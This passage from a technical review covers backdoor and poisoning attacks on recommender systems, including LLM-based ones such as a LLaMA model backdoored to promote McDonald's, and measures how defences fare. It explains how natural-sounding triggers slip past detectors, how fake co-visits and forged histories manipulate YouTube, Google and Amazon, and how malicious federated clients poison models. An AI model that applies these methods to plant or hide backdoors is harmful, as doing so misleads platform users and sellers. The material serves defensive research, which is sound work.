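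Paraphrasing does so much damage because a title is a name. The model has to recognise the film "Waterloo Bridge" from those two words, which have no meaning that a paraphrase could preserve. Another of the eight defences deleted three random characters from each title. On LastFM, this cut accuracy from 50% to 13% and still left the attack success rate at 75%.

To compare defences, the paper combines the two measures into one score:

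score = (fall in ASR − fall in accuracy + 1) / 2

A point of accuracy therefore counts as much as a point of ASR, which overrates any defence that harms ordinary recommendations. Suppose one list in 1,000 contains a marked item. On LastFM, paraphrasing would then prevent about one hijacked recommendation per 1,000 lists and lose about 200 correct ones. P-Scanner would lose about 90, although its average loss on LastFM over all six versions of the attack was closer to 50. Since P-Scanner works on the catalogue and not on each visit, an operator could reduce these losses by having a moderator check the flagged titles before removing anything.

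### Triggers that read naturally

P-Scanner's perfect scores should be read with some caution, because the same researchers designed the attack and the defence. They tested the scanner on titles it had not been trained on, but the strings of one or several words added to those titles were of much the same kind as in training. A character code is also the easiest of their three triggers to spot. The next table gives the ASR that remained with each trigger at the end of the title, for LastFM, MovieLens and Steam in that order.

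| Defence | "U+0D2E" | "Ethereal" | Five-word sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 46%, 85%, 78% | 56%, 82%, 74% | 41%, 82%, 45% |
| ONION | 91%, 93%, 74% | 79%, 84%, 70% | 74%, 76%, 38% |
| Paraphrasing | 5%, 2%, 5% | 43%, 62%, 78% | 38%, 13%, 33% |
| P-Scanner | 0%, 0%, 0% | 52%, 32%, 25% | 8%, 9%, 4% |

The one-word trigger "Ethereal" defeated P-Scanner in half of the LastFM tests, perhaps because it could pass for part of a musician's name. Paraphrasing also did much worse against this word than against the character code, since rewriting is less likely to remove a real word than a meaningless code. STRIP did not consistently get worse as the trigger became more natural. On Steam, it left an attack success rate of 78% with the character code but only 45% with the sentence. STRIP examines the model's behaviour, not the text, so natural wording alone shouldn't help a trigger get past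 it.

The second language model accounts for much of P-Scanner's success with "Ethereal". Without it, ASR was still 84% on LastFM, 82% on MovieLens and 75% on Steam. A general-purpose model not trained on the task left an ASR of only 7–14%, but it flagged so many legitimate titles that accuracy fell to 11–22%.

An attacker could make a more natural trigger than any of these, and work on other language models suggests that it would be harder to detect. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026), perplexity-based filters removed most word and sentence triggers but missed a writing-style trigger. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) used an emotional tone as the trigger and found that ONION did little better than random guessing, because no single word was out of place. It chose ONION's threshold to flag about 5% of clean text, which is more principled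 than using a fixed score of 150.

A product title is too short to show much of a writing style, but many recommenders also use descriptions, which are long enough. A seller could also use a word that legitimate titles already contain, such as "Premium". A filter could not sensibly remove that word, but the attack would be harder to plant because many real customers have seen "Premium" items and not chosen them. The seller's item would also have to compete with every other "Premium" product on the list.

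### When the trigger is an ordinary item

AlignPoison uses a popular product as its trigger and changes no titles, so ONION, paraphrasing and P-Scanner have no altered titles to detect or remove. Zhang and colleagues tested two detectors on AlignPoison's fake histories but left a systematic study of defences to others, so what follows is based on reasoning, not measurement.

Input filters for classifiers rely on triggered inputs differing from honest ones. With AlignPoison, a triggered input can be a customer's real purchase history, so a filter that removed the digital caliper would discard a genuine purchase. Even if the defender knew the exact trigger, the filter couldn't separate an attacker's query from a customer's visit when the two are identical.

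The operator could still use STRIP on the output by keeping the caliper as the last item, replacing everything before it, and checking whether the recommender keeps suggesting the metal clamp. But STRIP would flag a caliper case too, which a recommender should suggest to caliper owners whatever else they have bought. The test would also be less decisive than with BadRec. AlignPoison raised the target's hit rate in lists of ten by 22 to 52 percentage points, so many lists would lack the clamp even with the trigger present.

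SNT-BA, in which a single fake account triggers the promotion, may be easier to detect this way. *Single-Node Trigger Backdoor Attacks in Graph-Based Recommendation Systems* leaves detection to future work, but an operator could compute recommendations with and without each new account. An ordinary customer's account should barely affect what strangers see, whereas the attacker's account filled most of the top-ten places for a whole class of users. The test needs no retraining, but it must run before the account affects live recommendations.

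### Searching the model for a trigger

Neural Cleanse looks for backdoors in a trained classifier without seeing a triggered input. It relies on the fact that a backdoor creates a shortcut: a small change to any image is enough to get the attacker's label. For each label t, it searches for the smallest change that sends all the test images to that label. If m marks which pixels change and p is the pattern placed there, the search minimises

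loss( f((1 − m) · x + m · p), t ) + λ · ‖m‖₁

where f is the classifier and the last term penalises large changes. It then compares the sizes of the changes across labels with an anomaly index:

index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 × median distance from the median)

Suppose the median change covers 100 pixels, the median distance from that figure is 10, and one label needs only 20 pixels. That label's index is 80/(1.48 × 10), or 5.4. A value above 2 suggests a backdoor, and the change found by the search is an approximate copy of the trigger.

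The method has weaknesses even on images. *Narcissus* (2022) points out that it assumes the trigger occupies a small area. In *Imperceptible Sample-Specific Backdoor*, it wrongly flagged a clean face-recognition model. *SoK* (2023) adds that the search takes a lot of computation, and it has to be repeated for every label.

CIFAR-10 needs ten searches, one for each label. If each item in a recommender counts as a label, the Amazon Books data used to test IndirectAD needs 20,679 searches, and the largest catalogue in the SNT-BA experiments needs 91,599. At a minute per search on one machine, CIFAR-10 would take ten minutes and Amazon Books about two weeks. The number of false alarms also grows with the number of items. If the sizes for honest items followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of them would be small enough to be flagged by chance, or about 470 books in an Amazon Books catalogue with no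 backdoor.

The amount of computation depends on the kind of trigger, however. BadRec's string promotes any title that contains it, so an operator could search once for a string that gets random titles recommended, instead of searching once per item. TALLRec, which answers "Yes" or "No", would need at most two searches. For AlignPoison, testing the possible triggers would be quicker than testing the possible targets. The operator could add each book to the end of 100 sample histories and check the resulting recommendations. This would take about two million runs of the recommender, which is feasible for a large company.

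Deciding what counts as suspicious is harder. No small patch should make a classifier read every traffic sign as a speed limit, so finding one that does is strong evidence of tampering. But a single purchase is supposed to change a shopper's recommendations. Someone who buys the first volume of a trilogy should be shown the second, and the search would report that link just as it reports the one between the clamp and the caliper. Neural Cleanse would have to look for links that are too strong for the two items involved, and nobody has a reliable standard for that.

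### Pruning a model that consists mostly of vectors

Fine-pruning tries to remove a backdoor without finding the trigger. The defender runs clean inputs through the network, records how active each neuron is and removes the least active ones, since they may respond only to the trigger. The defender then trains the smaller network further on clean data to restore its accuracy. *Regula Sub-rosa* (2019) calls the method "blind" because the defender never finds out whether the model had a backdoor.

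How well pruning works depends on the attack. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020), pruning 60% of the neurons cut one attack's success rate on ImageNet photographs to below 10%, but an attack that used a different trigger for each image still succeeded more than 95% of the time. Pruning can also reduce accuracy on ordinary images, because a neuron that responds to the trigger may also help to recognise those images.

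The BadRec, AlignPoison and SNT-BA papers test neither fine-pruning nor Neural Cleanse. *Backdoor Attack with Mode Mixture Latent Modification* (2024) pruned a CIFAR-10 classifier in a layer of 512 neurons. Pruning would be hard to apply to matrix factorisation, which has no such layer, only user vectors and item vectors stored in two embedding tables.

A defender could prune the rows or the columns of the item table. Rows that clean inputs rarely use belong to items the service rarely recommends, so pruning them would remove obscure products, most of them legitimate. A column is one position in every item's vector. The SNT-BA experiments used vectors of 64 numbers, and deleting one position would change every item's score for every user. Deleting columns also couldn't remove the attacker's influence alone, because that influence lies in the direction of the target item's vector, and the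 same numbers encode whatever the model has learned from the item's real customers.

Recommenders built on language models have layers of neurons that can be pruned. The closest measured result is from AutoBackdoor, whose trigger phrase "fast food" made a chatbot recommend McDonald's. Li and colleagues planted this backdoor in LLaMA-3.1-8B with 200 poisoned examples, and its attack success rate (ASR) was 96.3%. Pruning lowered the ASR to 71.4%, and further training on clean examples instead lowered it to 73.5%. Some of the remaining successes may be normal behaviour, since any chatbot might recommend McDonald's when asked about fast food. But a second backdoor made the model claim that McDonald's is a famous AI company, which no clean model would do, and its ASR was still 78.5% after pruning and 68.8% after clean training.

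### Unlearning the planted association

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had never been in its training set. For classifiers, it can use the trigger that Neural Cleanse reconstructs. According to *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (2023), the defender stamps this trigger on clean images, keeps their correct labels and trains the network on them, which teaches it to ignore the trigger. *SCRUB-FL* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) does not need correct labels. It generates images that resemble suspected poison and trains the network to give every label the same probability for them, while preserving its predictions on clean images. The ASR fell to as little as 3.9%, with accuracy above 91%.

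The first method should transfer to BadRec if the operator can find the trigger string. The operator could add the string to random titles in the training lists and keep each user's real choice as the answer, which would teach the model to ignore the string. If the trigger is an ordinary item, the operator would instead need to know which histories were fake.

Several studies have measured unlearning on recommenders under that assumption, though only for fake profiles without a trigger. The main attraction of unlearning is speed. In interviews for *ERASE* (Lubitzsch, de Rijke and Schelter, 2026), team leaders at European companies said that deletions take effect only at the next weekly or monthly retraining. *ERASE* then tested seven unlearning methods on models trained with 1% spam. One method, SCIF, kept accuracy within about 5% of a retrained model's, or better, on all four datasets in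 the paper's summary. Another removed nearly all of the model's accuracy on a shopping dataset. However, the study measured only accuracy, which a promotion attack may hardly affect, so it doesn't show whether the promoted items lost their advantage.

In *Neighborhood-Aware Unlearning for Generative Recommendation*, Lubitzsch, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a bandwagon attack to promote one item at a time in a recommender that uses semantic IDs. They added fake users equal to 1% of users, then tried to make the model unlearn them. The first figure in each table entry is the difference, in percentage points, between the target item's hit rate in lists of ten and its rate in a model retrained without the fake users. The second is accuracy as a share of the retrained model's.

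| Method | Beauty | Sports | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (poisoned model) | 0.902 / 95% | 0.168 / 100% | 0.221 / 98% |
| More training | 0.767 / 96% | 0.281 / 103% | 0.823 / 97% |
| Forget the fake histories | 0.072 / 2% | 0.139 / 1% | 0.073 / 0.3% |
| Forget, then repair on real histories | 0.106 / 96% | 0.137 / 102% | 0.195 / 97% |
| Neighbourhood-aware unlearning | 0.081 / 96% | 0.138 / 102% | 0.074 / 97% |

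More training had little effect on the Beauty dataset and moved the target further from its proper rate on the other two. This suggests that fine-pruning may not work well, since it relies on more training to finish removing the backdoor. Forgetting alone, which trains the model to give a lower probability to the targets in the fake histories, ruined the recommender.

The distances in the last row are small, but the method seems to have suppressed the target almost completely instead of returning it to its normal level. In the retrained models, the target's hit rate was 0.072% on Beauty, 0.139% on Sports and 0.073% on Toys. A model that never recommended the target would differ from the retrained models by those amounts, which almost exactly match the distances in the last row. The difference is tiny in absolute terms because the items are so rarely recommended, but if a rival promoted an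 honest seller's product in order to get it suppressed, that product would lose all its recommendations.

Semantic IDs create a further risk. In an embedding table, each item has its own vector, so an update can lower one item's score while leaving the other items' vectors alone. A generative recommender instead multiplies the probabilities of an item's tokens:

P(item) = P(c₁) × P(c₂ | c₁) × P(c₃ | c₁, c₂)

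Lowering P(c₁), the probability of the target's first token, also lowers the probability of every other item that shares that token. In one test on the Beauty dataset, forgetting and repairing kept overall accuracy at 97% of the retrained model's, but only 87% for users whose true next item shared the target's first token. The neighbourhood-aware method adds a term that maintains the total probability of similar items, which raised accuracy for those users to 108% of the retrained model's.

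Even retraining a recommender from scratch without the attacker's fake users may not stop it from promoting an item if real customers have also interacted with the item. *TRU* (2026) deleted some ordinary users from a clothing dataset and retrained two recommenders from scratch. Items linked to those users appeared in top-20 lists only 12% and 18% less often, because the remaining users' histories still supported them. Deleting fake users might have a larger effect, particularly if the attack used a secret trigger that no customer has ever produced.

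## Robust training and provable limits on fake users

Filtering accounts before training and unlearning them afterwards both depend on knowing which accounts are fake. Other defences accept that some fake data will get into training and limit the damage it can do. That damage depends partly on the choice of recommender. In *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, Yan and Van Roy (2009) found that common nearest-neighbour methods can be highly vulnerable to manipulation, while two classes of method they call linear and asymptotically linear are relatively robust. Most later defences keep the operator's existing recommender and change how it is trained or how much weight each account gets.

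### Training against the worst small change

In adversarial training for images, the trainer alters the pixels of each training picture slightly, in whichever direction hurts the model most, and trains the model to give the right answer anyway. A basic recommender's inputs are a user number and an item number, which have no slightly altered versions. The standard method for recommenders, Adversarial Personalised Ranking (APR), therefore alters the learned user and item vectors:

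min over Θ of [ L(Θ) + λ · max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε of L(Θ + Δ) ]

Θ stands for all the vectors, L is an ordinary training loss such as BPR, ε limits the size of the change Δ, and λ sets the weight of the loss on the altered vectors. The inner step finds the most harmful change, and the outer step adjusts the vectors to do well despite it. The direction of the change matters, and *Towards Robust Recommendation* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2018 experiment in which noise chosen to do harm hurt a matrix factorisation model more than random noise did.

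The two versions also guard against different attacks. Altering pixels simulates an attacker who changes the input at test time, while altering vectors simulates the effect of fake users, who shift the vectors during training. The second simulation is less accurate because the shift fake users cause can exceed ε.

On images, adversarial training tends to lower accuracy on clean data, but many studies of recommenders found that it raised accuracy. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation*, tried to explain why with a simplified model. It has a single item, which each user either likes (r = 1) or dislikes (r = −1). The vectors of users who like it scatter around an average ū, those of the others scatter around −ū, and the sign of the dot product gives the prediction. After some ordinary training, one round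 of adversarial training leaves a lower error than one more ordinary round, with or without fake users, provided that ū is long compared with the scatter and

ε < min(‖u‖, ‖ū‖) / (ηλ)

where u is the user's vector and η is the learning rate. The update rule shows why the length of u matters. In this model, an adversarial step replaces u with

(1 − ηλε/‖u‖) · u + η(1 + λ) · r · v

where v is the item's vector. The alteration shrinks the old vector, so the correction turns it further towards the right answer. If ηλ is 0.1 and ε is 4, a vector of length 2 keeps 80% of its old value and a vector of length 0.5 keeps 20%. A vector of length 0.3 would flip to the opposite direction, which is why the theorem needs a limit on ε. Part of the proved advantage has nothing to do with robustness, however. Even when ε is 0, the adversarial step is 1 + λ times as large as an ordinary one, so the model simply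 learns faster.

Because the safe limit depends on the length of a user's vector, the researchers' method, PamaCF, gives each user a different ε:

ε_u = ρ · σ( (‖u‖ − m) / m )

where m is the average length of the user vectors, ρ is a common scale and σ is the logistic function from the BPR loss. A user whose vector has average length gets 0.5ρ, and one whose vector is twice as long gets 0.73ρ. *Improving the Shortest Plank* (2024) gives another reason not to treat everyone alike. Attacks usually affect a minority of users, so preparing every user for the worst case may make recommendations worse for the rest.

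The table shows how often unpopular target items reached users' top 50, in percent. Without an attack, the rate was 0.000 everywhere. RevAdv, the gradient-based attack described earlier, needed too much memory to run on MIND.

| Dataset | Attack | No defence | APR | PamaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla | Random | 0.148 | 0.201 | 0.070 |
| Gowalla | Bandwagon | 0.120 | 0.184 | 0.064 |
| Gowalla | Huang and colleagues | 0.201 | 0.034 | 0.021 |
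| Gowalla | RevAdv | 0.246 | 0.261 | 0.079 |
| Yelp | Random | 0.035 | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| Yelp | Bandwagon | 0.073 | 0.057 | 0.028 |
| Yelp | Huang and colleagues | 0.223 | 0.185 | 0.135 |
| Yelp | RevAdv | 0.153 | 0.098 | 0.045 |
| MIND | Random | 0.032 | 0.083 | 0.012 |
| MIND | Bandwagon | 0.169 | 0.068 | 0.016 |
| MIND | Huang and colleagues | 0.023 | 0.008 | 0.000 |

PamaCF had the lowest rate in every row. Across the experiments, it cut the attacks' success by an average of 45% compared with the next-best defence. Its weakest result was on Yelp, where Huang and colleagues' attack kept 60% of its effect. APR did worse than no defence in four of the eleven tests, though the difference was well beyond the variation between runs only for the random attack on MIND.

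The method also improved recommendations when there was no attack. On Gowalla, the share of users' held-out places that appeared in their top 20 rose from 11.4% to 13.5%, so an operator might adopt the method for its accuracy alone. Most of that gain came from adversarial training in general, since APR reached 13.1%. However, none of the four attacks tested has a trigger, and the attackers had no access to the model. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PORE*, argue that any defence tested only against known attacks invites new attacks designed to get around it.

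### Voting among many small models

Their alternative is certified robustness, a proof that covers every attack up to a stated size. Their method adapts bagging, which some of the same researchers had used to protect classifiers. The owner draws many small random subsets of the training data, trains a classifier on each, and gives a new image the label that most of them choose. If only a few images are poisoned, most subsets contain none, and the classifiers trained on them vote as they would have without the attack.

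A related method, deep partition aggregation, divides the data into non-overlapping subsets. A fixed rule assigns each record to a subset, so adding a record never moves the others, and each poisoned record can change only one classifier's vote. Suppose 100 classifiers vote on a road sign, with 60 votes for "stop", 30 for "speed limit" and 10 for other labels. Fourteen poisoned records could at worst make the count 46 to 44, and "stop" would still win. A fifteenth could produce a tie, so the certificate covers up to 14 poisoned records.

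PORE applies the random version to recommenders:

1. Draw s users at random and take their complete histories.
2. Train a recommender of any type on these histories, and record its top N′ items for each of the s users. Users outside the sample get no recommendations from it.
3. Repeat with new samples, and count the votes for each item separately for each user.
4. Show each user the N items with the most votes.

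In theory, the vote includes a recommender trained on every possible sample of s users, which is far too many to train. Jia and colleagues trained 100,000 recommenders on the two smaller MovieLens datasets and used their vote counts to calculate confidence limits for the true vote shares. The chance that the guarantee is wrong for even one user is at most 0.1%.

The guarantee has two numbers, e and r. Let I be the user's top-N list without an attack and I′ the list after one. Then

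|I ∩ I′| ≥ r for every possible set of at most e fake users

At least r of the original N items therefore stay on the list. The attacker may know the recommender and all its data, and each fake user may rate every item in the catalogue. If the set I instead consists of the hidden items that the user is known to like, r/N is a lower bound on precision, the share of recommended items that the user likes.

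Suppose a shop has 20 customers and each recommender trains on two of them. Ana appears in 19 samples, once with each of the other customers. Each of these 19 recommenders votes for one item to show her: 8 vote for the lantern, 6 for the map, 3 for the kettle and 2 for the novel. Her list has two places, so she sees the lantern and the map. Each fake user adds one sample that includes Ana, and therefore one vote that the attacker can direct, but doesn't change the original 19 votes.

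| Fake users | Worst the attacker can do | Original items guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Raise the kettle to 5 votes, below the map's 6 | 2 of 2 |
| 3–10 | Tie with or overtake the map | 1 of 2 |
| 11 or more | Raise both the kettle and the novel to at least 8 votes | 0 of 2 |

The second item is much harder to remove because the attacker has to divide the new votes between two replacements. PORE's proof accounts for this, but a direct extension of bagging considers each item separately and gives a weaker guarantee. On MovieLens-10M, the largest dataset tested, bagging's guarantee disappeared with a single fake user.

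### How many fake users PORE can cover

Real samples have to be much larger than two users, so each fake user gets into many of them. Let f be the share of a user's samples that contain no fake user. When each recommender chooses one item (N′ = 1), PORE can guarantee at least one of the N original items if

q > (Q + 1/f − 1) / N

where q is the vote share of the user's strongest original item and Q is the combined share of the N strongest items that were not on the list. The term 1/f − 1 is the number of new votes for each old one. Since q can't be more than 1, no guarantee is possible once this term reaches N. For lists of ten, that gives the following upper limits.

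| Dataset | Real users | Users per sample | Most fake users that any guarantee could cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | 943 | 200 | 10 |
| MovieLens-100K | 943 | 300 | 6 |
| MovieLens-1M | 6,040 | 500 | 27 |
| MovieLens-1M | 6,040 | 1,000 | 13 |

Even these limits apply only to a user for whom nearly all the recommenders suggest the same film, so most users are guaranteed protection against fewer fake users. Huang and colleagues' attack used 47 fake users on the smaller dataset and about 300 on the larger one, MovieLens-1M, where DLDA used about 60. The guarantee would not have covered either attack on MovieLens-1M. Training each recommender on a smaller sample would extend the guarantee to more fake users, but each recommender would learn from less data.

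PORE's vote reduces accuracy only slightly. The next table compares its precision with that of one recommender trained on all the data, for lists of ten recommendations and without an attack.

| Dataset | Type of recommender | Single recommender | PORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | Item-based | 33.1% | 33.3% |
| MovieLens-100K | BPR | 35.0% | 35.2% |
| MovieLens-1M | Item-based | 27.0% | 26.3% |
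| MovieLens-1M | BPR | 32.4% | 36.3% |

For this comparison, Jia and colleagues used samples of 300 and 1,000 users, rather than the defaults of 200 and 500 they used for certificates. They report that accuracy without an attack was similar across sample sizes, so the mismatch probably matters little. The main drawback is the amount of computation required. On MovieLens-10M they trained only 1,000 recommenders because each one took longer, and having fewer votes widens the confidence limits and weakens the guarantees.

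The calculation also has to start from clean data. If an operator's records already contain fake users, the operator can still run the vote, but the certificate then protects a list those users have already influenced.

Jia and colleagues suggest two ways to get stronger guarantees. One is to limit how many items a fake user can rate. A fake user who rated all 1,682 films in MovieLens-100K would add 1.7% to the dataset's ratings and be easy to notice. The other is to use knowledge of how a particular recommender works, which the current proof ignores.

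### Triggers and promoted items

The proof uses the number of samples without fake users, not the contents of the fake histories, so it holds whether or not those histories include a trigger. The same is true of classifiers. A classifier trained on a clean subset gives the same vote on a stop sign with a yellow note as it would have without the attack, because it never learned to associate the note with the attacker's label. PORE can likewise compute a certificate for a shopper who has bought AlignPoison's caliper, using the votes for that shopper.

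This guarantee holds only if the attacker only adds records. The attackers in *BadNets* and SNT-BA train the model themselves, so they decide whether to use voting at all. PORE's proof also covers only fake users, not altered products such as BadRec's marked titles. Those titles would be in the catalogue that every recommender reads, including recommenders trained on samples without fake users.

PORE's guarantee does not stop an attacker from promoting a single item unless it covers every item in the list. Suppose the attacker in the shop example wants Ana to see the novel and opens five accounts. The novel now has 7 votes and takes the map's place. The guarantee still holds, because one of the two original items stays, but Ana sees the novel. Similarly, in a list of ten, the target item could reach every user even if nine items were guaranteed to stay.

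With its default settings, PORE cannot give that guarantee on MovieLens-100K. When each recommender chooses one film, the tenth film on a list can have at most 10% of the votes. A single fake user adds 27 votes for every 100 existing ones, and all of them could go to the target. Letting each recommender choose ten films would make a full guarantee possible in principle, since ten films could then each have a high vote share. Jia and colleagues leave promotion attacks to future work, for which they want a certificate that limits how many real users could see the target item.

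### Making accounts earn their influence

An older approach gives new accounts almost no influence and lets them earn more. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* summarises Resnick and Sami's 2007 influence limiter. The method borrows from prediction markets, where traders gain or lose depending on whether they moved the price in the right direction. The limiter tracks how much each account's rating changed the prediction for a given customer. If the customer later rates the item, the system can calculate whether that change improved or worsened the prediction.

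The limiter caps the harm an account can do on the next item at the total good it has done so far plus a small allowance of c/n, where n is the number of fake accounts the operator wants to withstand and c is the total damage the operator will tolerate. If a rating could do more harm than that, the limiter gives it only part of its normal effect. With n = 500 and c = 5, every account starts with an allowance of 0.01. An account that improves predictions by 0.04 may then do up to 0.05 of harm, but its net damage is still at most 0.01. All 500 accounts together can do net damage of at most 5, summed over all items. Resnick and Sami call such a system (n, c)-robust, and the bound doesn't depend on the number of honest raters.

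This protection discards some of the information in honest newcomers' ratings until they have a record. Resnick and Sami proved that the information lost from each honest rater is at most proportional to log(n/c). They also proved that any (n, c)-robust system must lose about that much in the worst case, because a knowledgeable rater and a lucky guesser look alike for the first few ratings. Raising n/c from 100 to 10,000 only doubles the logarithm, so preparing for a hundred times as many fake accounts only about doubles the worst-case loss. But no useful recommender can withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts, since it would have to ignore everyone's ratings.

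Rankings have no right answer, but the limiter partly avoids this problem by using the customer's own later rating as the answer. It therefore does not count every promotion as damage. If fake accounts promote an obscure camera and the customer likes it, the accounts gain influence. Services that record only clicks and purchases would need another way to tell that a customer disliked a recommendation.

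Resnick and Sami also point out that their bound covers only the immediate effect of each rating. A fake rating can change how the recommender uses later ratings, and an attacker who knows the algorithm can plan for this. The bound also limits total prediction error, not the number of lists an item appears on. Lam and Riedl's results showed that a change in predicted ratings can be a poor guide to what users see. An attacker could concentrate all the error the bound permits on one item already close to the top ten.

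### False updates in federated recommenders

In the decentralised systems mentioned earlier, also called federated recommenders, users' devices (the clients) send model changes to a server. Each person's history and user vector stay on the device. This protects privacy, but the server can't check the histories for signs of fake users. A malicious client can therefore send false changes with no plausible history behind them. Wang and colleagues call this model poisoning.

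The usual defence comes from federated classifiers and replaces the average of the clients' updates with something less sensitive to extreme values. For example, the server can take the median of each number, which in a classifier gives a sound result as long as fewer than half of the clients are malicious. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Byzantine Robustness in Federated Recommendation from Sparse Aggregation Perspective*, found that this protection largely fails in recommenders. Every client helps to train every part of a shared classifier, but an item's vector gets updates only from people who have interacted with that item. If d honest clients and m malicious ones send updates for an item, the malicious ones control the median when

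m > d

On Steam, a dataset of 3,753 video game players, an attacker who controls 5% of clients has 197 accounts. About 97% of the games have fewer than 200 interactions, so 197 identical false updates would outnumber the honest ones for nearly every game. Obscure items are easier to promote with fake profiles for the same reason.

The researchers' attack, Spattack, is designed to make recommendations worse for everyone. In its strongest version, the attacker sees all the honest updates and sends their opposite for every item. The table shows how often the user's true next item ranked in the top ten when mixed with 100 random items, so random guessing would give about 10%. Without an attack or defence, the rate was 46% on MovieLens-1M and 69% on Steam.

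| Way of combining updates | MovieLens-1M: 1%, 3%, 5% malicious | Steam: 1%, 3%, 5% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 21%, 17%, 14% | 13%, 13%, 13% |
| Median | 44%, 8%, 9% | 23%, 8%, 6% |
| Trimmed mean (drops extreme values) | 42%, 8%, 9% | 25%, 7%, 6% |
| Krum (keeps the update most like the others) | 36%, 8%, 9% | 21%, 7%, 6% |
| Norm clipping (shortens long updates) | 45%, 43%, 21% | 13%, 13%, 13% |

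On MovieLens-1M, all four defences worked well against 1% malicious clients. At 3%, the median, trimmed mean and Krum did worse than the plain average, which still includes honest updates, whereas a median controlled by the attacker discards them. Norm clipping remained effective longest on MovieLens-1M but was almost useless on Steam, where most games have few players. The paper's percentage losses imply that, even without an attack, using the median lowers the hit rate on Steam from 69% to about 50%.

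The attack does not require the attacker to see honest clients' updates, which would be a strong assumption. When 10% of clients all sent the same random noise, the protected recommenders still lost 81% to 97% of their performance. Encrypting honest clients' updates would not be enough to stop the attack.

A second attack with the same name promotes items instead. In *Spattack*, Yan, Hao and colleagues (2026) aimed to promote a target item to one group of users without changing everyone else's recommendations. For example, a seller of health supplements might want to reach older people. The attacker picks a few items that group members are likely to use, such as medications and walking canes. Each malicious client then trains two sets of invented user vectors, one on those items and similar ones and the other on random items, and pushes the two sets apart. It calculates changes that raise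 the target item's score for the first set and lower it for the second, then sends these changes to the server.

On MovieLens-1M, with 0.1% of clients malicious (about six accounts), the target item reached the top five recommendations of every user in the target group and 3.8% of other users. On MovieLens-100K and Steam, with 0.2% malicious, it reached everyone in the target group and 6.3% of other users on each dataset. These rates are far higher than those for fake profiles at a similar budget, because the attacker can directly specify the change to the item's vector.

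The attack is less selective than it appears from the percentages. The published rates on Steam are consistent with a target group of 61 players, so 6.3% of the players outside that group would be about 230 people, nearly four times the size of the target group. In lists of ten, the item reached 58% of the players outside the group.

That leakage also matters for the strict definition of a backdoor, which requires the effect to stay dormant without the trigger. A user belongs to the target group if their history contains all the chosen items, so those items could act as a trigger, much as the caliper does in AlignPoison. Yan and colleagues measured exposure both with and without the items, and the effect was not dormant because it reached more than half of the users without them.

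They also tested seven defences. The median weakened the attack most on the two MovieLens datasets. This fits the counting rule, since six malicious accounts can outnumber the honest clients only for items with fewer than six honest updates. The median stopped working once at least 1% of clients were malicious, and it noticeably worsened ordinary recommendations. Some other defences, including Bulyan, strengthened the attack by weakening the few honest updates that obscure items receive. Yan and colleagues suggest combining the median with a few of the updates closest to it, which would discard less honest information. This combination would not protect an item with ten honest buyers if eleven malicious clients all sent the same update.

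## Manipulation of real platforms and the controls they use

Almost every hit rate so far comes from an experiment on a public dataset, with a recommender the researchers ran themselves. On a live service, an attacker must get past account checks and fraud teams, and a researcher who succeeds changes what real customers see. Two groups of researchers nevertheless tested attacks on large websites. A criminal case in New York and studies of fraud on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, show what people attempt for money.

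### Forged histories on YouTube, Google and Amazon

The attack by Xing and colleagues described in the first section, which forged requests in visitors' names, always worked on new YouTube accounts but was less reliable on real ones. Of 22 volunteers with long viewing histories, 14 saw a promoted video beside each of three videos they chose to watch. Longer histories tended to give more protection, although one account with almost 3,500 past viewings still showed a promoted video nearly 80% of the time.

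The researchers also uploaded two short videos of their own and asked volunteers to watch one after the other. About 65 views of each were enough for YouTube to link them. When the researchers then added the first video to a new account's history, the second was the top suggestion beside 80 of 114 test videos. New accounts without the first video in their history did not see the second.

This small test fits the strict definition of a backdoor better than most attacks called backdoors. The volunteers' views created the link between the two videos, and the first video was a trigger that the attacker could add to a watch history or leave out. AlignPoison's published results don't compare histories with and without the trigger. However, YouTube treated the pair like any two videos that people watch together, so nothing inside the system would have looked abnormal.

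On Google, the researchers forged searches to move chosen web pages up a person's results. One version of the attack relied on Google's use of recent searches, and the other on its use of long-term search history.

| | Recent searches | Long-term history |
|---|---|---|
| Pages in the top ten that moved up | 371 of 846 (44%) | 851 of 4,959 (17%) |
| Lower pages that reached the top ten | 358 of 1,290 (28%) | 80 of 11,020 (0.7%) |
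| How long the effect lasted | Four searches or ten minutes, whichever came first | 72% of a sample of 100 survived 60 more searches |

The long-term figures use a definition of success that favors the attacker. Xing and colleagues tried 25 sets of search terms for each page and counted a success if at least one set worked and its effect survived 20 unrelated searches.

On Amazon, forged page views and forged searches each put about 78% of best-selling products into the recommendations on a new customer's home page. The attack succeeded less often with randomly chosen products, and least often with the least popular ones. By contrast, obscure items usually gain the most from attacks that use fake profiles. A forged history can only use links that already exist between products, and an obscure product has few of them.

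A website can block this kind of forgery by requiring each request to carry a token that only its own pages issue. But the operator can then no longer learn from what people do on other websites, which some services want to use for personalisation.

### Fake co-visits on five websites

Fake co-visits can affect everyone who looks at an item. In 2017, Yang, Gong and Cai, in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, tested them on lists such as "People who viewed this also viewed". A co-visit is one person viewing two items in the same session. According to a report from Google that the paper cites, YouTube divided the number of co-visits by the product of the two videos' view counts:

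s(i, j) = w_ij / (w_i · w_j)

The attacker picks an existing video j, called the anchor, and tries to get the target video t onto its list. Adding m fake co-visits lifts the target above a listed video k when

(w_jt + m) / (w_t + m) > w_jk / w_k

A video's rank depends on the share of its views that came from people who also watched the anchor, because the anchor's own view count cancels out. Suppose the last video on the list has 2,000 views and shares 100 of them, or 5%, with the anchor. To pass it, a target with no shared views needs 16 fake co-visits if it has 300 views and 1,579 if it has 30,000. A brand-new video would need only one, which helps to explain why YouTube left videos with very few views out of its lists.

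The researchers spent about a week estimating what they could not see, then ran the attack for three weeks from a single computer. On each site they chose 20 items to promote and 20 to demote.

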